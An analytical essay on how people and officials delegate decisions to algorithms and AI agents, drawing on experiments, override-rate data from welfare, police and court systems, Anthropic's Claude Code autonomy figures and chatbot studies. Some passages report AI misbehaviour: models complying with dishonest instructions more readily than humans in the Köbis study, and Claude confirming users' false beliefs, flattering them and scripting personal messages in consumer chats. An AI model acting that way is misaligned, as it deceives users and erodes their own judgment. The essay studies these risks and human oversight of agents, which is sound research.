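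Schaap and colleagues conclude that the balance between control and results depends on the kind of decision. Their choice of numbers may also explain some of the difference. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, while a 95% accurate dating service is not much better than a 75% accurate one. People might have cared more about control over their investments if the returns had been 9% and 11%. Participants also had to choose one of the two agents and could not make the whole decision themselves, so the experiments show what people prefer in an agent when they are going to use one anyway.

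### Choosing who will judge you

An applicant for a heating allowance wants to know who will decide about her, but she has no decision of her own to delegate. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) describes an online experiment on people in a similar position.

Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid, and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired participants, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings. If they disagreed, one person's choice was selected at random. The human was a stranger with nothing to gain. The algorithm was trained on people's decisions in an earlier study.

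The decision had no correct answer, since people can reasonably disagree about whether someone should keep money won by luck. More than 64% of participants chose the algorithm, although earlier research on moral decisions suggested that they would want a human.

The researchers tested whether people chose the algorithm because they expected it to be impartial, as Weber thought people expected an office to be. They sometimes revealed which painting each participant had preferred, which gave the human decision-maker a possible reason to favour one of them. The share choosing the algorithm was high whether or not such favouritism was possible. Fear of bias may not have been the main reason for their choice, or a shared taste in paintings may have been too trivial to worry them, whereas favouritism in a real office might involve race, family or politics.

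Participants who had earned more than their partners through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm. They may have hoped a human would recognise what they had done, although participants' own ideas of fairness did not explain their choices.

Most participants chose the algorithm in advance, but after seeing the results they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, even when the researchers accounted for how the money had been divided. A researcher could therefore report algorithm appreciation or mild aversion, depending on whether they recorded only the choices or only the ratings.

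The decision mattered more to people than who made it. They judged it largely by how much money they received and by their own view of fairness. They accepted a division based on a principle of fairness other than their own, but reacted very badly to one based on no principle. A benefits office might therefore gain more by making its decisions consistent enough to explain than by changing who makes them.

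### Getting rid of a hard choice

People who decide for others have another reason to delegate, because someone else may take the blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). One participant could divide money equally among himself and three others, or split most of it with one of them. He could also let that person, who stood to gain just as much, decide. The two who might lose out could then pay to punish anyone in the group. When the second person chose the unfair split, that person received most of the punishment, even though the first had handed over the decision.

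This supports the theory that politicians delegate to avoid blame. But Bartling and colleagues point out that some people delegated such choices even when nobody could punish them. These people may have wanted to avoid feeling responsible.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) examined whether an AI can serve the same purpose. Participants chose between donating $5 to buy a mosquito net for one child (the default) and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They gained nothing either way, and the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Some participants could hand the choice to an AI, and others to another participant.

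Among 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those offered the AI delegated the decision, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when offered the AI and 18.3% when offered a person. Most people still decided for themselves. In the larger study, people delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical and no money would be paid (25.9%), but they delegated to a person less often when the donation was real.

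When people answer hypothetical questions, they may therefore underestimate how readily they would give a difficult decision to AI. The difference is only about four percentage points, though, and the human alternative was an unknown participant with no special expertise. People might have been more willing to delegate to a doctor or a charity worker.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that people persuade themselves that AI is good at moral decisions so they can hand over responsibility with a clear conscience. Participants who could delegate to AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. When participants could instead delegate to a person, their ratings of AI did not differ in this way.

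That is decent evidence that people adjusted their beliefs, but the change was small. A simpler possible explanation is that students who delegated to the AI thought it would choose better. Of these students, 44% said the AI would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with about 4% and 44% of those who delegated to a person. However, the students who chose the AI may have been hiding their real motive, even from themselves.

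Delegation can also make it easier to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues used a task in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a program, about 75% were honest. When they could set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% told the program to be fully accurate.

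The vague goal let people benefit from cheating without having to tell the program to lie. A director could do much the same by telling a program that decides benefit claims to "reduce spending" and letting it choose which applicants to refuse. In further experiments with written instructions, AI models were much more likely than human agents to carry out openly dishonest requests. Restrictions on the models reduced this but usually did not stop it.

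### From a laboratory to a benefits office

All these experiments involve small sums. In Zurich, the average principal valued control at roughly one Swiss franc in the low-stakes games and two in the high-stakes ones, in a session that paid about 75 francs in total. This value rose in proportion to the stakes, which suggests that control could be worth a lot when much more is at stake. But two levels of small payments cannot show how someone would decide about a pension or an operation. With more to lose, people might be more reluctant to give up control, or more willing to pay for an expert.

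Keeping control also takes unusually little effort in a laboratory. Participants have nothing else to do, and in the experiment with the shapes they had unlimited time for each choice. A caseworker who decides fifty files herself may have to work all evening. She may value control as much as the students did and still give it up because she is tired. The experiments therefore probably overstate how firmly officials hold on to routine decisions, and experiments on civil servants are a better guide to this.

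The participants also act outside any institution. A caseworker may have to explain to a manager why she rejected a recommendation, and a colleague may resent her for working more slowly. Applicants usually can't choose between a caseworker and a program, but many of Chugunova and Luhan's participants who accepted an algorithm's decision had chosen the algorithm themselves a few minutes earlier.

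The experiments are least informative about whether people would want a decision back after giving it up for years. Someone who lets an algorithm choose a pair of shapes can still make the next choice alone, just as well as before. But an office loses skills and records as it comes to rely on a program. People might resist if they foresaw this, but they might also agree to each small step because it seems easy to reverse. To find out, researchers could let people delegate a skilled task for several months, measure how much skill they lose, and then ask what they would pay to have the decision back.

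## What officials do with algorithmic recommendations

In practice, officials differ widely in how often they reject an algorithm's recommendation. Polish job centre clerks rejected fewer than one in 100 of the computer's results, while the typical Kentucky judge went against the recommendation for about two thirds of the defendants it covered. Neither figure directly measures how much these officials trusted the tool.

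### Offices that rarely said no

In 2014, job centres in almost 350 Polish towns and cities began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the computer used 24 pieces of information, some of which clerks collected in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list. The list for a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. About two thirds of people went into the second profile, which gave them access to the most help. About 30%, many of them ill, disabled or addicted, went into the third, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

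Clerks officially had the final say, but early statistics indicate that they changed just under 1 in 100 results. Most did not have time to consider each case in detail. They also feared what supervisors might do if somebody later questioned the change. The labour ministry had described the tool as advice but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, which is unlikely to have encouraged clerks to disagree with it.

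Clerks do not seem to have followed the algorithm because they thought it was good. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it.

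Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form while the woman makes her complaint, and the program assigns one of five risk levels, which determines measures such as patrols. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, cites a 2022 audit by the research group Eticas, which found that officers changed only about 5% of the levels. He attributes this largely to overwork and to the extra report that officers must write to justify a change.

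The same article discusses RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009 to estimate risks such as escape, self-harm and violent reoffending. Prison staff consult it when they advise on temporary leave and parole, and judges see the result. Martínez Cristóbal argues that judges defer to it almost completely, because a judge who released a "high risk" prisoner would take the blame for any new crime. His evidence is mainly legal commentary and includes no count of decisions, so it supports his claim about judges' motive better than his claim about what they do.

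Officials who defer to RisCanvi are relying on a tool that makes serious mistakes. A 2024 audit found that its full assessment missed about 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, partly because its designers had prioritized avoiding false alarms.

### Officials who kept their own judgment

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions, hoping to send fewer people to jail before trial. The law recommended immediate release without a money bond for defendants with a low or moderate score, but judges could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

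Many of those released had to put up money first, contrary to the law's recommendation. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, though some judges did so for more than 70% and others almost never. According to The Intercept (2020), nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

Virginia had a similar experience when it introduced a score to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter term. The share who received such a sentence fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge followed the recommendation in about 40% of cases.

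A software fault at a child protection hotline let researchers see what staff do when a score is wrong. Workers at the hotline, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the program marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, although a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the program read some records as zeros and displayed wrong scores.

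*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for the same calls. Workers investigated 66% of the calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those that the program had marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise. The workers did not know that the program was showing wrong scores, but they had heard the caller and could look up the original records.

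This is good evidence that the workers were not following the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they can catch any kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the correctly calculated score as the right answer, and a worker who reads the same records is likely to come close to it. If the model itself had been wrong about a family, the records might have misled the worker too. Workers were also worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. More than half of the wrongly marked calls still led to an investigation.

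Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, paid even less attention to a similar score. They meet in teams to discuss each report of maltreatment, and the county let randomly chosen teams see the score after an initial discussion. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. They found just two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both the team moved towards looking into the report.

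The caseworkers didn't object to scores in principle. They sometimes made a game of guessing the number, and they never criticised a score that matched their own judgment. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful, and one of them said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained it away. They thought the program had given too much weight to the family's history or a parent's drinking, or that its data didn't show that the parents were already seeing a counsellor.

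They were right that the program lacked some of this information. It used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report. It also predicted whether a child would have to leave home within two years, while the team had to decide whether the new report justified an investigation. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions. But the meetings took place soon after the county adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so they may have relied on the score more at other times.

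Sweden's public employment service provides the largest set of records. Its algorithm recommends that jobseekers either look for work on their own or join a programme, such as coaching or training. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. The caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so each caseworker saw a similar mix of people.

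Rambjer used these near-random meetings to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. One of her tests was how many of the people left to search alone had a full-time job within six months. Caseworkers who are good at recognising who can manage without help should do well on this test. Their rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's would have been if it had left the same share of people to search alone, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm. Jobseekers were also less likely to find work if they met a caseworker who departed from the recommendations more often.

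Poor forecasting may not be the main reason. In one group of cases, caseworkers had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, and some wrote that the person was likely to find a job anyway. Those jobseekers found work more often than randomly chosen ones would have. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. But only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and having to write it down may have made them unusually careful.

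### What an override rate leaves out

These figures are less comparable than they look, because officials could disagree in different ways and at different cost.

| System | Data | Recommendations rejected | What rejecting one involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Early official statistics | Just under 1% | Possible trouble with a supervisor |
| VioGén, Spain | Audit published in 2022 | About 5% | An extra report, and officers could only raise the risk level |
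| Swedish employment service | 130,705 decisions, 2022 | 13.5% on average | A written reason or a committee's approval in some cases |
| Allegheny County, calls marked mandatory | August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% | A supervisor's approval |
| Kentucky bail | Cases after the 2011 law | About 63% for the median judge | No penalty |

Even a precise override rate does not show how often officials gave way to the tool, because they might have made the same decision without it. Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office judge 1,000 applications without seeing the program's recommendations, and 900 of their decisions match. If they follow 950 of the recommendations once they can see them, they have given way in 50 of the 100 cases where their own decision differed. If they follow 990, they have given way in 90 of those cases.

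More generally, if officials would make the recommended decision on their own in a share *a* of cases and follow the tool in a share *f*, they defer to it in (*f* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the cases where they would have decided differently. This assumes that they never reject a recommendation they would have agreed with on their own.

| Share of recommendations followed | Would agree unaided in 70% of cases | In 90% | In 95% |
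|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Gave way in 83% of disagreements | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | Gave way in 97% of disagreements | 90% | 80% |

VioGén's 95% could therefore come from officers who always follow their own judgment or from officers who rarely do. The Polish figure is harder to explain without deference, but it would be weak evidence of deference if clerks would have agreed with almost every result anyway. The complaint that profiling was useless is consistent with this, since clerks gain little from a tool that only confirms what they already know.

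Data from before Allegheny County adopted the tool allow a rough estimate of how often it changed workers' decisions. Workers used to investigate 58% of the calls that the program would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The tool therefore seems to have led them to investigate about three in ten of the calls they would otherwise have closed (13 of 42 percentage points). The estimate is rough because the calls before and after were different, and because the fault left some of the later ones unmarked.

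Officials sometimes disagree with an algorithm without the disagreement being recorded. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe Polish clerks who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a decision to suit what the unemployed person expected. Swedish caseworkers could update a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, so they could have influenced the results by changing what they entered, as some Dutch officials could. Spanish officers had no way to record that they thought a risk level was too high.

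Other records may show a disagreement that did not happen. Sweden did not record the final assignment in every case, so Rambjer sometimes had to infer it from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If someone found a job before an intensive course began, it could look as though their caseworker had rejected the course. In Kentucky, a judge might accept that a defendant was low-risk and still require money bail. That judge disagrees with the legislature about what to do with low-risk defendants, so a more accurate score would not change the decision.

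Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing decisions made with and without the tool. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) does this for a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let child protection teams see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, but not higher-risk ones. The score's influence faded over time. Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool, so she had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

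An override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides were good decisions, so an agency would be wrong to set a target for it, high or low. Swedish caseworkers apparently made outcomes worse by departing from the algorithm, while Allegheny's workers avoided some of their own algorithm's mistakes. In a field experiment with hundreds of American child protection workers, Grimon and Mills found that human oversight of an algorithm could make decisions both more efficient and more equitable (*Better Together?* (2025)).

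### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation despite other available information that should have led one to reject it. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a hotline worker who closes an alarming call because the score is 3. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false alarm, such as a worker who investigates a family only because the score is 19. A researcher has to know what other information was available to the official to identify automation bias.

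In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow a prediction more often when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of how each teacher would perform, along with other information that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the experiments. The first two involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

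This does not show that civil servants weigh advice well, because someone who trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much would look unbiased in this comparison. The participants also had no backlog or supervisor, which Polish clerks and Spanish police seem to have worried about. Martínez Cristóbal cites Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on automation bias, but their results fit better with his point that officials defer because of how their offices treat them.

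The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a poor prediction if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. An official with this bias might reject as many recommendations as a fair-minded colleague, but her rejections would benefit different people.

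The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, or already been less prejudiced than the public. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens, and how far it applies to officials is uncertain.

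A study by Alex Albright, described in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), found that Kentucky judges rejected the recommendation of release without a money bond more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stereotyping could produce this gap, but so could information that judges have and researchers lack, and court records don't show judges' reasons. The average override rate would hide the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for a comparable gap in Allegheny County and did not find one. After the tool arrived, workers investigated more of the highest-risk calls about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children.

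### Why some officials defer and others don't

Overwork is part of the explanation in both Poland and Spain. Staff had time to form an opinion in Douglas County, where a whole team spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and in Allegheny County, where a worker typically spent 25 to 35 minutes taking a call and writing it up. Being busy pushes officials towards whatever takes the least effort. For a Polish clerk that meant accepting the profile, but a busy Kentucky judge could just as easily ignore the score and set bail in the usual way.

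Blame explains more of the differences. A Polish clerk could get into trouble for changing a result but probably not for accepting one, so following the computer was the safe choice. Most American state judges have to win elections or reappointment, and Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, while hardly noticing a harmless person in jail. Overruling the computer was therefore often safer for a judge. In both Douglas County cases where a score changed the decision, the caseworkers likewise moved towards the choice that would be easier to defend if a child came to harm.

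Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low risk score could also give judges political cover for a lenient decision. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from the institutions around them. If judges mention a score mainly when it supports what they already wanted to do, a high rate of following scores could be a sign that they are deciding independently.

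New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac note that the state's governor appoints its judges and two successive governors supported the reform. This fits the explanation based on blame, but the reform also changed other parts of the bail system, so how the state chooses judges may have mattered less than it seems.

Officials also need information they can use to challenge a recommendation. Allegheny's workers had the call itself and the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers only a number may even have helped, because a neat summary of the family's history might have discouraged them from checking the records. Swedish caseworkers could question the jobseeker, but they saw only the recommended category and not the score behind it. They therefore could not tell which cases were borderline, and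 so where their own opinion was most likely to help.

Professional standing probably also matters. A judge has the authority to reject a score without asking anyone, while a job centre clerk answers to a supervisor. Standing is hard to separate from the other conditions, because the judges in these studies also faced different kinds of blame and had no one checking how they used the tool. In a more informative comparison within one office, Cheng and Chouldechova found that Allegheny workers who had started after the tool arrived followed its scores more closely than colleagues who had screened calls without it.

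However, Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for the faulty scores. Experienced workers investigated more calls in general, so some of what looks like independent judgment may just be an older habit of investigating more.

Even so, child protection agencies have high staff turnover, and an office could become more deferential just because the people who remember working without the tool leave. This could happen without any decision by managers, and the override rate might fall so gradually that the tool seemed to be improving. An agency could check by hiding the recommendation in a small random sample of cases each month. This would show how often staff agree with the tool on their own, and give newer staff some practice at deciding without it.

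## How people use AI that acts for them

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. People who use agents mostly choose them for themselves and can change their minds from one task to the next, unlike the Polish clerks and Kentucky judges, who worked with tools that somebody else had chosen. The companies that sell these systems can see how much users let the agents do, and some published figures in 2026.

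### Letting the agent run

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and cover Claude Code, a programming agent built on the company's Claude models. A user describes a task, and Claude Code works until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Each stretch of work is called a turn. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

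Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the AI run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent with more, and not only from better models.

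The experienced users are an unusual group. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it well before then. Suppose 20 out of 100 new users always let it run freely and 80 never do. If half of the 80 quit and everyone else stays, the share who let it run freely rises from 20% to 33% without anyone changing their habits. Some of the reported increase probably does come from users changing their habits, but the published averages don't separate that from the effect of cautious users quitting.

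### Less oversight, or a different kind

Anthropic argues that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Their reasons for interrupting give this some support. In 32% of interruptions, the largest share, they corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

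The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users pay more attention, though. A user who approves each step can say no when asked and has little need to interrupt. Once she turns off approval requests, interrupting is the main way left to stop a mistake, so interruptions could rise even if she pays less attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. A researcher would need to know how many bad actions each group let through to settle the question.

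Approving every step may not have been much of a safeguard either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so the 97% is as hard to interpret as an official's low override rate. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed for whole tasks, so they seem to have saved their attention for decisions they had an opinion about.

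The same division appears in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

The line between method and policy is not always clear. If a user asks for a program that deletes old customer records and the agent decides that records are "old" after two years, it has made a choice about both. The designers of the Dutch student grants system made choices of this kind when they turned the rules on travel expenses into code.

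People who knew their subject well delegated more work at a time. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the AI, and one from an expert led to about twelve. In the standard theory of delegation, a principal delegates a decision because the agent knows more, but here the best-informed principals delegated the most. This may be because experts are better at describing what they want and recognising a bad result. However, the AI model rated expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may let the AI take more actions whoever writes them.

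Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they did not. Supervision seems least common on the tasks that are hardest to follow, although approving each step is also less practical when a task has hundreds of them.

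Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, and almost half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. A benefits office has no similar way to test whether it was right to refuse benefits to a roofer.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A second program now checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can still choose to approve each step, but most people who never open the settings now delegate the checking as well as the work. The earlier figures are better evidence of what users want, because people then had to turn approvals off themselves. A higher figure in 2027 might only mean that users had kept the new default.

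### Who writes the code and who steers it

Google's figures come from its own engineers. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and later 75%, and human developers reviewed all of it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

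These figures are compatible because they count different things. If an engineer rejects the AI's first approach in one sentence and the AI then writes 500 lines, the AI has written all the code, but the change still needed a human. About 12% of DeepMind's changes needed neither steering nor a contribution from a human. The figure for the other 88% doesn't measure how much steering each change took, so it could include both a one-line correction and a week of redesign.

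As with Claude Code, the company that makes the AI also decides what to count and holds the records, so outsiders cannot recount the numbers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely let its agents run. DeepMind published its figure alongside a finding that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, and a large human share fits that finding. Neither company's interest makes its numbers wrong.

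### Asking a chatbot what to do

Programmers mostly delegate technical work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for people handing over more personal decisions. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

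It rated each conversation for three risks. One was that the AI might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the neighbours were spying on her. The other two concern delegation:

- A user hands over a value judgment when she lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. Asking for its opinion now and then is mild, regularly asking whether she is a good person is moderate, and trusting only its moral guidance is severe.
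- A user hands over an action when the AI largely decides what she does about something that matters to her. Asking whether to send a message now is mild, and leaving many decisions to it in different parts of life is severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of one in 6,000 for actions, which would be about 250 conversations in the sample. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean nearly 17,000 cases a day.

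The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending, and they appeared to use its messages with few or no changes.

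The low rate of severe cases partly reflects the method. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, and few conversations cover many parts of a person's life. Someone who asks Claude about her job on Monday, her sister on Tuesday and her rent on Wednesday, and always follows its suggestions, might receive three mild ratings even though she delegated many of her decisions that week.

Sharma and colleagues count a decision as disempowering only if it rests on false beliefs or goes against the person's own values. By this standard, they point out, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. The standard is reasonable for judging a single conversation, but it leaves out much of what makes delegation hard to reverse. An office may be content with every decision its program makes, even after its caseworkers have forgotten how to assess a claim. Sharma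 and colleagues do suggest that small handovers could compound, and connect them to the argument that humans may gradually lose influence over society.

Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues think this may show that short-term ratings capture people's long-term interests poorly, or that people have a lasting wish to defer. Flattery may also be a reason, particularly where Claude confirmed what someone already believed.

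Some people later regretted a message they had sent, and returned to tell the chatbot that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The study found signs of such misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

In the experiments on control, people gave up money to keep choosing between coloured shapes, yet some AI users let the AI write their messages to a romantic partner and approved of the result. Choosing a shape takes no effort and nobody dreads it, whereas a difficult message takes effort and might go wrong, so handing it over brings immediate relief. Most people who rate a conversation with the AI highly are probably rating that relief, since few of them can yet know how the decision turned out.

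### Albania's virtual minister

Governments have also begun to give AI systems a public role. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella a minister of state. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents.

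Diella's title suggests much more authority than the appointment gave it. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a human. Rama said that tender decisions would move to Diella gradually, and the government did not say at the time what human oversight there would be. The appointment is evidence of what Rama wanted to promise, but it doesn't show that a program was awarding contracts.

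A program that scored every bid fairly would still control only part of a tender, because officials decide what to buy, who may bid and how much weight to give price. If they specify a road machine that only one local firm owns, the program will pick that firm every time, and the contract will look less corrupt than if a minister had approved it.

Another problem with Rama's promise is that the prime minister runs the system and can change it, so a bidder who distrusted him before has little more reason to trust Diella. Independent central banks are meant to solve the same problem. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when a video of Diella addressed parliament. They were objecting to Rama at least as much as to the software, and their protest is weak evidence of what bidders or taxpayers thought.

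### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah started with a much smaller decision in October 2026, when it let an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for topical acne treatments in a one-year pilot (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The service costs from $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list, which limits the harm it can do, much as a cap limits a generous caseworker.

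Physicians check its work in three stages, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, sets out.

| Patients | What a physician does | If the AI chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it in time |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | It may go unnoticed unless it is in the sample or the patient complains |

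In the first stage, the AI recommends and the physician can veto. From the second stage on, the AI decides, and the physician can correct it only afterward. The third stage combines a police patrol (the weekly sample) with a fire alarm (patients' complaints), much as Congress does when it oversees agencies.

The early stages are good for finding common mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200 and physicians recognise every mistake they see. The chance that they see none is about 61% over the first 100 patients (0.995¹⁰⁰), but only about 8% over the first 500. If the AI makes a serious mistake with only one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that all 500 cases look fine. Rarer mistakes are left mostly to the weekly sample. If that sample covers a tenth of prescriptions, each mistake has a one in ten chance of being in it.

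This is tolerable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using. For a drug that could do serious harm in a single dose, 500 clean cases would be much too few, and reviewing a prescription afterwards might be too late.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes the delegation fairly easy to reverse. The legal relief ends after twelve months unless somebody acts to continue it, whereas the program in the benefits office continues until the council acts to end it. The company may not use the relief for other services, and everyone must approve changes to the protocol in writing. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes, or advertise the arrangement as the state's endorsement.

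The agreement also provides for reports to the state and allows the company to share data with state-vetted auditors. If that works, outsiders will be able to learn more about a few hundred acne patients than about millions of Claude users. The pilot is too new to show whether the physicians find many mistakes, or whether they approve the first 100 cases without checking them carefully, as programmers do with permission requests.

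### Choosing a tool and being governed by one

An acne patient in Utah can still go to a doctor, and a programmer can close the session and undo the changes. Both chose their AI agent and can dismiss it. The roofer who applies for a heating allowance did not choose the program that scores him, and he cannot take his application to another county. His neighbours may use an AI agent at work every day, but that does not mean they have agreed to let a program score his application or their own. Even in the Global Dialogues, whose participants were at ease online, very few wanted an AI to make their community's decisions.

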